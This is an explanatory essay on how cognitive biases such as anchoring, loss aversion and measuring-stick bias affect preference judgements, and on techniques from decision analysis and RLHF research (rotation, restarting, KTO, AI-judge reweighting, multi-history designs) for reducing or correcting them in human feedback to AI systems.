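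Restarting can also help in swing weighting, where people judge how important it is to improve each attribute from its worst level to its best. Rent may be important when flats cost between €700 and €900, but it should get much less weight once only flats between €790 and €810 are left. People often reduce the weight too little. Lahtinen and colleagues suggest removing low-scoring options, asking for the weights again, and repeating this until the ranges can't get any narrower.

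Someone revising a cover letter could do something similar by saving every draft and comparing the best three the next day, in random order and without seeing the old scores. For a patient leaflet, a new rater could make the comparison, since they would have no reference point from earlier rounds.

Restarting is less effective with AI feedback because the options that earlier choices ruled out may never have been generated. Comparing three short leaflets again won't produce the long one with better headings. To get it, the rater would have to return to the original request and guide the system through another series of drafts, which takes much more work than restoring the original figures in a table.

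### What the simulations tested

Lahtinen and colleagues tested combinations of these techniques in their Even Swaps simulation, with the same assumed biases and random error as for the ordinary method. For each case, the researchers generated 5,000 random sets of options. They also generated 100 sets of attribute weights for each number of attributes. Slides on the work give these results:

| Method | Same choice as an unbiased process |
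|---|---|
| Fixed real reference option | 86% |
| Virtual reference | 92% |
| Virtual reference and auxiliary measuring stick | 94% |
| Rotating reference, auxiliary measuring stick and restart | 93% |
| Virtual reference, auxiliary measuring stick and restart | 98% |

The virtual reference alone prevented almost half of the wrong choices, although it worked less well as measuring-stick bias increased. Adding the auxiliary measuring stick helped a little more on average. The new methods' advantage over the ordinary one grew with the number of attributes, probably because errors can accumulate over more swaps.

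The method in the last row always made the right choice when there was no random error. Only half the settings included random error, so its overall failure rate of 2% means it failed about 4% of the time in those settings. But it needed about twice as many swaps as the others. Simulated users don't get tired, so the results don't reflect how the extra questions might tire real users.

The results also don't show how much rotation or restarting would help alone, because the researchers tested both only in combination with other techniques. The last two methods differ mainly in whether they use a rotating or a virtual reference. The virtual one did better by 5 percentage points, but the extra swaps may explain some of this difference.

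Jenytin's earlier simulation, with 2,500 random tasks in each setting, also supported the general approach. A technique from Lahtinen and Hämäläinen (2016) did best in 72% of settings, while using only a virtual reference did best in 15%. The virtual reference was significantly better than the ordinary method in 76% of settings.

The main weakness of both simulations is that they tested the techniques against the biases the techniques were supposed to cancel. Jenytin warns about overfitting to these biases, since real people may have others, and recommends checking whether the techniques are simple enough to use. The simulated users also had the same loss factor for every attribute, so rotation could not give the wrong sign. Lahtinen's dissertation, *Improving the practice of model based problem solving* (2018), claims only that it is "sometimes" possible to find paths on which biases cancel.

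### Asking real people from both ends

A related technique has worked with real participants. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, asked 336 people about choosing between flats described by three attributes. In the standard procedure, people start with one attribute at its worst level and improve it until the change is worth as much to them as improving another attribute from worst to best. If the starting level acts as an anchor, they stop too soon. Sun and colleagues found that this bias affected the weights people gave the attributes, and that combining questions based on the most important attribute with questions based on the least important one reduced the bias.

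Suppose three attributes have true weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a person always stops at 80% of the right level. Questions based on the most important attribute give the middle one a weight of about 27%, while questions based on the least important give it about 31%. Using both sets brings the result closer to 30%.

But both sets include the same comparison between the most and least important attributes. The person's answer implies that the most important attribute is 3.1 times as important as the least important, when the true ratio is 2.5. Combining the sets cannot cancel this error because it has the same direction in both. The weights can therefore be more consistent and still be inaccurate.

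*Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* (2025), an earlier experiment with 320 people, found that using opposite anchors and avoiding anchors both reduced the bias. In the slider example, a developer could start the marker at 0 for half of the ratings and at 100 for the rest. If raters again move it only 80% of the way, an answer worth 70 gets 56 from one end and 76 from the other. The average is 66, which is still too low. An answer worth 50 would average 50. Opposite starting points therefore still pull average ratings toward the middle of the scale, equally from both sides.

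### Training the rater

Analysts have also tried training people to avoid biases. *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis* (Hämäläinen and Alaja, 2008) tested this on the splitting bias, in which describing an attribute in more detail increases its weight. University students and local residents judged priorities for regulating a lake and river system. After instruction and training, most students avoided the bias, but nearly all the residents still showed it. The total weight they gave an attribute grew in proportion to the number of parts the researchers divided it into.

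AI feedback forms could easily cause the same bias. A form with separate lines for facts, doses and sources but only one for readability may lead raters to give accuracy more weight than they intend. Hämäläinen and Alaja also discuss balancing the structure of the problem. A feedback form could do this by using the same number of lines for each main quality, so that raters wouldn't have to notice their own bias.

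*Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes a longer programme. People first practise on a task unrelated to the real decision, using values that the analyst gives them. They then use the method on a familiar decision of their own, and finally on the real one. Two oyster habitat managers tried it, and their weights appeared free of the prominence effect, the tendency to give the most important attribute too much weight in a choice. A trial with only two people shows that the programme is feasible, but not that it works in general.

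*Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues) provides stronger evidence that training can help professionals. The experiment included most of the national risk analysts in one European country. But training that reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, may not reduce loss aversion, which is a different bias.

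Sun and colleagues conclude from earlier research on anchoring that educating people or encouraging them to reflect often has limited effects, while changing the structure of the task works more consistently. This is a reason to try changing the questions first, but it doesn't show that doing so works better in general. *Mitigating cognitive bias to improve organizational decisions*, a review by Fasolo, Scopelliti and Heard, found a lack of studies comparing ways to reduce bias. The review covers 100 experiments, according to LSE's *Research creates framework for mitigating organisational bias*.

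For people who rate AI output, the three-step programme could begin with scoring leaflets by invented priorities, such as "safety counts twice as much as length". They could then judge something familiar, such as recipes, before moving on to real leaflets. This might suit annotators who stay for months, but few ordinary chatbot users would agree to it. Fatigue may also keep raters from applying what they have learned, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest it as a reason why training in the regret rule did not carry over to their space game.

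### Conditions for using the techniques with AI feedback

In Even Swaps, an analyst knows the options and attributes, controls the questions, and can wait until the end to act on the answers. Some of these conditions often don't hold for human feedback to AI systems.

The direction of the bias may be unknown. A good leaflet could raise the next leaflet's score by acting as an anchor, or lower it by making the next one look worse in comparison. The experiments with virtual dogs and blurred faces did not show one consistent pattern. Rotation can cancel a bias in either direction, as long as the bias reverses when the baseline does.

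Some biases don't reverse when the baseline changes, so they don't cancel out. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people changed their answers because they believed the answers would shape a learning system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. A rater who exaggerates the importance of warnings for this reason will do so whichever baseline the question uses.

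The virtual reference and the auxiliary measuring stick also require attributes that people can identify and vary separately. A leaflet's accuracy, length and compulsory warnings nearly meet this requirement, but the warmth of a condolence letter does not, because making a sentence warmer may also make it longer or less sincere. Rotation and restarting are easier to use here, since raters can judge whole outputs. But developers would still need to separate the attributes to check whether raters are equally loss-averse about each one.

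Developers also need control over the questions, which they have when paid annotators work through a queue of stored outputs. But a person revising a cover letter with a chatbot chooses what to ask for next, and would soon get annoyed if the chatbot kept asking whether they wanted an old draft back.

Even with control, developers may not get enough answers from each person. In the first rotation example, suppose each answer has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The average of one answer from each baseline has the wrong sign about 19% of the time, even though the bias has cancelled. With four answers from each baseline, this falls to about 4%. But a rater who remembers the pair will not give eight independent answers. Developers could collect the answers from different people, but they would then learn about the group's average preference rather than any one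 rater's.

Keeping the options fixed is the hardest condition to meet in live training. If a system changes after every answer, the second question in a rotated pair may be about behaviour the system no longer shows. Developers can avoid this by storing a batch of outputs and collecting answers to the questions from both baselines before updating the system. They would have to repeat this for every batch, because raters' reference points may also change as the outputs improve.

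Under these conditions, the techniques are most promising when paid raters judge stored leaflets, code or factual answers, with either rotation or a restart. Most of the techniques are poorly suited to someone coaching a chatbot through a personal letter, although that person could still easily compare saved drafts the next day.

### The closest tests and a better one

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues come closest to testing these ideas with human feedback to AI systems. They changed the question and trained the raters, but they did not give raters different histories or check whether opposite biases cancelled.

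*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) tested a different way of asking for answers. The answers came from language models, but the paper's method of measuring anchoring would also be useful with people. Before some questions, the models saw a high or low number, described as coming from either an unrelated random-number generator or a reliable source. The measure compares how far the estimates moved with how far apart the high and low numbers were. The models should ignore the random numbers but may reasonably follow the reliable ones.

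Earlier drafts can also be informative, as the second leaflet draft was, so a technique should not remove all their influence on later scores. To test for this, an experiment could show some human raters a useful earlier draft and others an irrelevant one, such as a very long leaflet about a different medicine. A good technique would reduce the irrelevant draft's influence much more than the useful draft's.

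To test rotation, researchers could randomly assign raters to three groups that all judge the same stored pairs. One group would answer once, another would answer once from each baseline, and the last would answer twice from the same baseline. The last group is needed because two answers together contain less random error than one, even if rotation doesn't reduce bias. Each pair should involve a trade-off, such as between a more accurate leaflet and a shorter one. A separate panel could set the standard by judging the pairs without seeing any earlier drafts.

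Researchers should also measure loss aversion separately for accuracy and brevity. They could use pairs that differ in only one of these and ask raters how large the difference seems from each baseline. If a 4-point gain in accuracy feels like 4 points but a 4-point loss feels like 4.8, the loss weight for accuracy is 1.2. Before looking at the raters' choices, researchers could use these weights to predict which pairs rotation will get wrong.

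## Correcting biased answers after they are collected

Developers can try to correct biased answers by calculation once raters have given them and it is too late to change the questions. To do this, they first need to know something about the bias.

### Why more answers may not help

Suppose raters compare leaflets A and B over a long session. Early in the session, 60% of answers favour A. Late in the session only 30% do, and 40% of all answers are late. The pooled share for A is:

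(0.6 × 60%) + (0.4 × 30%) = 48%

Chance can easily move this figure by 10 points either way with 100 answers, but only by about 1 point with 10,000. More answers bring the estimate closer to 48%, which gives B a narrow majority, but they don't show that 48% is the right target. The winner also depends on how long the sessions last, since A wins if fewer than a third of the answers are late.

In general, if a share f_i of the answers comes from condition i, and a share p_i of those answers favours A, then:

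pooled share = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + fₙpₙ

With two conditions, this simplifies to p + fδ, where p is the share for A in the first condition, δ is how much that share changes in the second condition, and f is the fraction of answers that come from the second condition. Here that is 60 − (0.4 × 30) = 48. Neither formula depends on the number of answers.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies this formula to annotators under prolonged stress, which may change the outputs they prefer. The paper proposes the stress effect as a hypothesis and does not test it, but the algebra holds for any shift that raters share, including a path effect.

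A shared shift is different from correlation between answers. Annotators who work for the same contractor may give similar answers, so each extra person adds less information. For groups of n people whose answers have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Correlation makes the estimate less precise but doesn't change fδ. Even 1,000 independent raters would produce the full shift if the same conditions pushed each of them in the same direction.

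A reward model that fits the pooled share exactly gives A a lead of ln(0.48 / 0.52), or −0.08, whereas the early answers alone would give +0.41. Later training can amplify such a change. During reinforcement learning, developers usually penalise a system for moving too far from its starting point. If training reached the optimum under this penalty, a change of Δr in the reward difference would multiply the odds of producing one output instead of the other by exp(Δr / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of a share that rises from 50% to 53%, which changes the reward difference by 0.12. The odds then rise by 13% if λ is 1, but more than triple if λ is 0.1. Real training only approximates this optimum, and nobody has measured the size of the effect in a deployed system.

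### Adjusting answers with an estimated bias

Decision analysts have tried estimating a bias and then removing it from people's numerical answers. Anderson and Hobbs (2002), in *Using a Bayesian Approach to Quantify Scale Compatibility Bias*, did this for measuring-stick bias. They asked fisheries experts with management responsibilities in the Lake Erie basin to make trade-offs between attributes, and modelled each answer as a combination of the true ratio between two weights, the person's bias and random error. In simplified form:

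log(stated ratio) = log(true ratio) ± bias + random error

The sign depends on which attribute supplies the unit. The analysis produces a range of plausible values for each weight and each person's bias. In most cases, the bias was large and in the predicted direction.

The tenant who overweighted the measuring stick shows how this can work. When asked in euros, the tenant values a minute of commuting at about €1.54. When asked in minutes, the tenant's answer implies about €2.60. If the bias is equally strong in both units, the calculation correctly gives a true value of €2 (the square root of 1.54 × 2.60) and a bias factor of 1.3 (the square root of 2.60 ÷ 1.54). Anderson and Hobbs also found that a simple procedure for assessing the weights appeared to eliminate the bias, so this calculation may not always be necessary.

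Asking for everything twice isn't always possible. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, instead propose corrections based on general estimates of loss aversion and of how people distort probabilities. They apply them to two standard ways of measuring utility, the value a person puts on an outcome on a scale from 0 (the worst outcome) to 1 (the best):

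- In the probability equivalence method, the person states what chance of the best outcome, with the worst as the alternative, would be as good as getting a middling outcome for certain.
- In the certainty equivalence method, the person names the certain outcome that would be as good as a given gamble.

Under the standard theory, both methods should give the same utilities, but they often don't. Suppose a patient says that a moderate state of health is as good as an 80% chance of full health. The standard theory takes the utility of that state to be 0.80. But a loss-averse patient may treat the moderate state as the reference point and demand better odds before risking it. If we leave out the distortion of probabilities, the corrected utility is:

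u = p / (p + λ(1 − p))

Here p is the stated chance and λ is now the loss-aversion multiplier. With λ at 2.25, the utility falls from 0.80 to 0.64.

In an experiment, these corrections removed the discrepancies between the two methods. This is good evidence that the corrections were useful, though two methods can agree on a wrong value. Bleichrodt and colleagues describe their estimates of the biases as speculative. They recommend the corrected utilities when an analyst can't resolve the inconsistencies with the person in a session.

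The result depends heavily on λ. *A parametric analysis of prospect theory's functionals for the general population* (Booij, van Praag and van de Kuilen, 2009) estimated λ at 1.6 in a representative sample of 1,935 people, which would make the patient's corrected utility 0.71. *An Effective and Simple Tool for Measuring Loss Aversion* (L'Haridon, Webb and Zank, 2021) found a median of 1, which means no loss aversion and no correction. If the patient is like the median person in that experiment, correcting with λ = 2.25 adds an error of 0.16 to an accurate answer.

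### The reference point in Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, may sound like a way to make this kind of correction to AI feedback, but it doesn't adjust raters' answers. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed it to train language models on outputs that people have simply marked as desirable or undesirable. For a desirable output, training tries to raise this value:

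value = w × sigmoid(c × (r − z₀))

The weight w sets how much desirable outputs count, and c sets how quickly the curve flattens. The reference point is z₀, and the implied reward, r, is the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to produce the output now than before training.

To estimate z₀, the algorithm takes a small batch of examples and pairs each prompt with an output written for a different prompt. It averages r over these mismatched pairs, replaces a negative average with zero, and uses the result for every output in the batch. For example, if the four values of r are 0.4, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, z₀ is 0.2.

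So z₀ describes how far the model has changed and doesn't reflect what any rater has seen. Suppose one rater has just read ten excellent leaflets and another ten poor ones, and both reject the same leaflet. If the two rejections are in the same batch, KTO treats them identically. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that z₀ differs from a person's own reference point, which they say would give too much weight to the outputs that person had recently judged.

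KTO's default settings don't include loss aversion either, because they give desirable and undesirable outputs the same weight. After adjusting for the number of each, the researchers generally got the best results by giving desirable outputs between 1 and 1.5 times the weight of undesirable ones. Removing z₀ lowered scores by about 4 points on two tests of reasoning and mathematics. That is a good reason to keep z₀ in the algorithm, but it doesn't show whether z₀ resembles a rater's reference point.

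KTO would not undo the pooled bias in the leaflet example either. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when answers conflict and both kinds of output have equal weight, KTO moves towards the majority answer, which here is B. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) adds people's distortion of probabilities to KTO and similar methods. It uses a typical curve from experiments with money, because no data are available on how people actually perceive a model's possible outputs.

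### Using an AI judge to discount biased answers

A different approach is to keep the answers as they are but give some of them less weight. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to decide how much weight each answer should get. They start from the Bradley-Terry formula with the precision factor that can represent a tired rater, which researchers call the rationality parameter, or β. Developers usually give every answer the same β, but Horter and colleagues calculate one for each answer:

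β = sigmoid(s × (θ − D))

D is the AI judge's estimated probability that a cognitive bias influenced the answer, θ is a threshold, and s sets how sharply β falls around θ. On the larger dataset, θ was 0.4 and s was 30. An answer with a D of 0.3 therefore gets a β of 0.95, while one with a D of 0.5 gets 0.05 and has almost no influence on training.

The researchers tested this on BRU (205 questions) and CogBias (about 29,000), two sets of multiple-choice questions that tend to provoke known biases. One question describes a politically active woman called Linda and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. Many people choose the second option, which can't be more likely than the first. For each question, the researchers kept the correct option and the one the bias favours.

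No human raters took part. In the main test, the researchers generated three biased answers for every correct one, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train a language model. The table shows how often the resulting language model chose the correct option on CogBias.

| Correct to biased answers in training | β fixed at 1 | β adjusted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
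| 1:3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1:5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The language model scored 42.4% before any of this training. When trained on mostly biased answers with a fixed β, it learned to choose the biased option almost every time, so the adjustment made a very large difference. On BRU, the adjusted model scored 49.2% and the fixed versions about 10%. The adjusted model also beat the untrained model by 8.3 points, but this could be chance because there were only 21 test questions. The CogBias training did not significantly change the model's score on a separate truthfulness test.

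The method's success depends on how well the judge recognises each bias. The judge identified the more biased of the two options 98% of the time on BRU and 82% of the time on CogBias. On CogBias, accuracy rose by more than 80 points for all 21 biases that the judge recognised over 85% of the time, and by at most 1 point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. The judge was so consistently wrong about some biases that the researchers reversed its verdicts, using 20 labelled examples of each bias to decide when to do so.

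In these datasets, identifying the biased option amounts to identifying the right answer, so the trained model may mostly be learning the judge's own answers. Horter and colleagues don't include a comparison with a model trained only on the judge's verdicts, which would show how much the simulated raters' answers add. They also tested a less accurate judge by adding noise to its estimates. The adjustments still helped more than they harmed when the judge's accuracy fell to 57%, but for this test they only recalculated β and did not retrain any models.

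Path effects would be harder for the judge to detect, because it is given the prompt, the two outputs and the choice, but not what the rater saw earlier. That input is enough when the misleading information is in the question, as it is in these datasets. But the input for a leaflet comparison is the same whether the rater has just read ten long leaflets or none, so the judge would also need the rater's history.

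Horter and colleagues recognise that letting an AI system overrule people's stated preferences may be paternalistic. They reply that they do so only where long-running psychological experiments show that people choose less rationally. This defence is reasonable for the question about Linda, which has a correct answer, but weak for the tone of a condolence letter.

### Scaling a preference and shifting it

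If both possible answers to a question get the same β, it only rescales the raters' preference. A path effect can reverse the preference, so the formula needs another term:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β × (r(A) − r(B)) + b)

A positive b moves answers towards A and a negative b towards B. For example, b might be negative if A is the longer leaflet and raters have got used to short ones. A change in standards that affects both outputs equally would cancel out, as it does for the actions in COACH. The table shows how often raters would choose A with each kind of distortion.

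| A's true lead | β = 1, b = 0 | β = 0.5, b = 0 | β = 1, b = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 82% | 82% |
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 38% |
| −1 | 27% | 38% | 8% |

Only the shift makes B win when A's true lead is 1. When A's true lead is 3, both distortions produce 82%, so a developer with answers about only that pair could not tell which distortion had occurred.

Horter and colleagues' results fit this distinction. Fixing β at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 instead of 1 did not stop the model from learning the biased answers. In another test on BRU, they set β according to how likely the question was to provoke a bias, regardless of the simulated rater's answer. The model was then right 9.4% of the time, compared with 54.6% when β depended on the answer.

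Their method works because it gives the two possible answers different values of β. One correct answer with a β of 0.95 initially has more than six times as much influence on training as three biased answers with a β of 0.05 combined, so it can outweigh a biased majority. However, the formula then no longer describes how a rater chooses. If the correct option leads by 1 point, the formula gives the rater a 72% chance of choosing it and a 49% chance of choosing the biased option, which adds up to 121%. The formula is better understood as a rule for deciding which answers to count.

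Survey researchers make a similar distinction for ratings. Rossi, Gilula and Allenby model both each respondent's typical score and how much of the scale the respondent uses in *Overcoming scale usage heterogeneity*. This can correct for someone who always scores harshly or stays near the middle. But a path effect may make the same rater generous at the beginning of a session and harsh at the end, which a single correction per person would not fix.

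### What one history cannot reveal

Suppose all the raters have just read a series of short leaflets, and 30% of them choose A, the longer one. The log-odds, ln(0.3 / 0.7), are −0.85. Let d be the log-odds that the raters' underlying preference would produce. The answers show only that d + b = −0.85, and many combinations fit:

- The raters prefer B, and the short leaflets had no effect (d = −0.85, b = 0).
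- They have no preference, and the short leaflets made them favour B (d = 0, b = −0.85).
- They prefer A, but the short leaflets more than cancelled this out (d = 0.41, b = −1.26).

Statisticians call this an identification problem. A million more answers from people who had read the same short leaflets would make the estimate of −0.85 very precise but would not separate d from b.

A second history can help. Suppose a randomly chosen half of the raters read long leaflets first, and 60% of them choose A, which gives log-odds of 0.41. The other half read short leaflets, and 30% choose A. If the two histories shift the log-odds equally in opposite directions, then:

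d + b = 0.41

d − b = −0.85

Adding the equations gives d = −0.22, and subtracting them gives b = 0.63. Without either shift, about 44% of raters would choose A, a slight preference for B. Collecting more answers now helps determine which one raters prefer. With 100 answers per group, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from −0.51 to 0.07, so the preference could go either way. With 1,000 per group, it runs from −0.31 to −0.13.

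The solution still depends on the assumption of equal and opposite shifts. There are really three unknowns, because each history could have its own shift, but only two observed shares. Different assumptions give very different answers:

| Assumption | Underlying share for A |
|---|---|
| Only the short leaflets shift answers | 60% |
| The short leaflets have twice the effect of the long ones, in the opposite direction | 50% |
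| The effects are equal and opposite | 44% |
| Only the long leaflets shift answers | 30% |

The true share could even lie outside this range. If long leaflets lower the log-odds of choosing A over B by 0.5 and short ones lower them by 1.75, the underlying share for A is 71%. The experiment reliably measures the difference between the two shifts, about 1.25, but not the undistorted preference.

The calculation with euros and minutes relied on the same assumption, and it worked because the tenant's bias was equally strong in both units. Rotating the baseline relies on the assumption too.

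### Testing whether the shifts are equal

The most direct test is to add a third random group that reads no leaflets before comparing A and B. If the shifts are equal and opposite, about 44% of this group should choose A. A result of 60% would suggest that only the short leaflets had an effect. With 400 answers, the margin of error is about 5 points, which is small enough to distinguish 44% from 60% but too large to distinguish it reliably from 50%.

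If developers consider this group's answers undistorted, they can use them directly for A and B and don't need the assumption. The estimated shifts would then be useful mainly for correcting older data. But people who have read no leaflets in the experiment have still read leaflets at home, and their reference points come from those. Developers who treat their answers as undistorted are choosing to correct for the leaflets read in the experiment but not for those read at home.

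Researchers could also vary how many leaflets each group reads first, for example 5, 20 or 40. If the effects are equal and opposite, the two groups' log-odds should move away from the same starting value by equal amounts. If one group's answers move steadily and the other's barely change, the assumption is wrong. The test should include several pairs of leaflets, because the shift may be symmetrical for length but not for accuracy.

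Another option is to include items with known answers. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) presents a system that either makes a decision itself or passes it to a human expert. The system estimates the expert's current reliability from their recent results. The paper cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The paper's own experiments used simulated experts whose accuracy changed over time.

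For leaflets, developers could occasionally include pairs in which only the longer leaflet contains the compulsory warning, and others in which only the shorter one does. A rater who makes more mistakes on both kinds of pair may be getting tired, which a lower β can represent. A rater who increasingly chooses the shorter leaflet in both cases has probably shifted towards brevity. To tell these apart, developers would need to record whether each mistake favoured the longer or the shorter leaflet, as well as the number of mistakes. They could then correct other judgements of factual leaflets, as long as the shift was similar when no warning was missing. Condolence letters have no known correct answers, so developers would have to compare raters with different histories and decide which history to treat as neutral.
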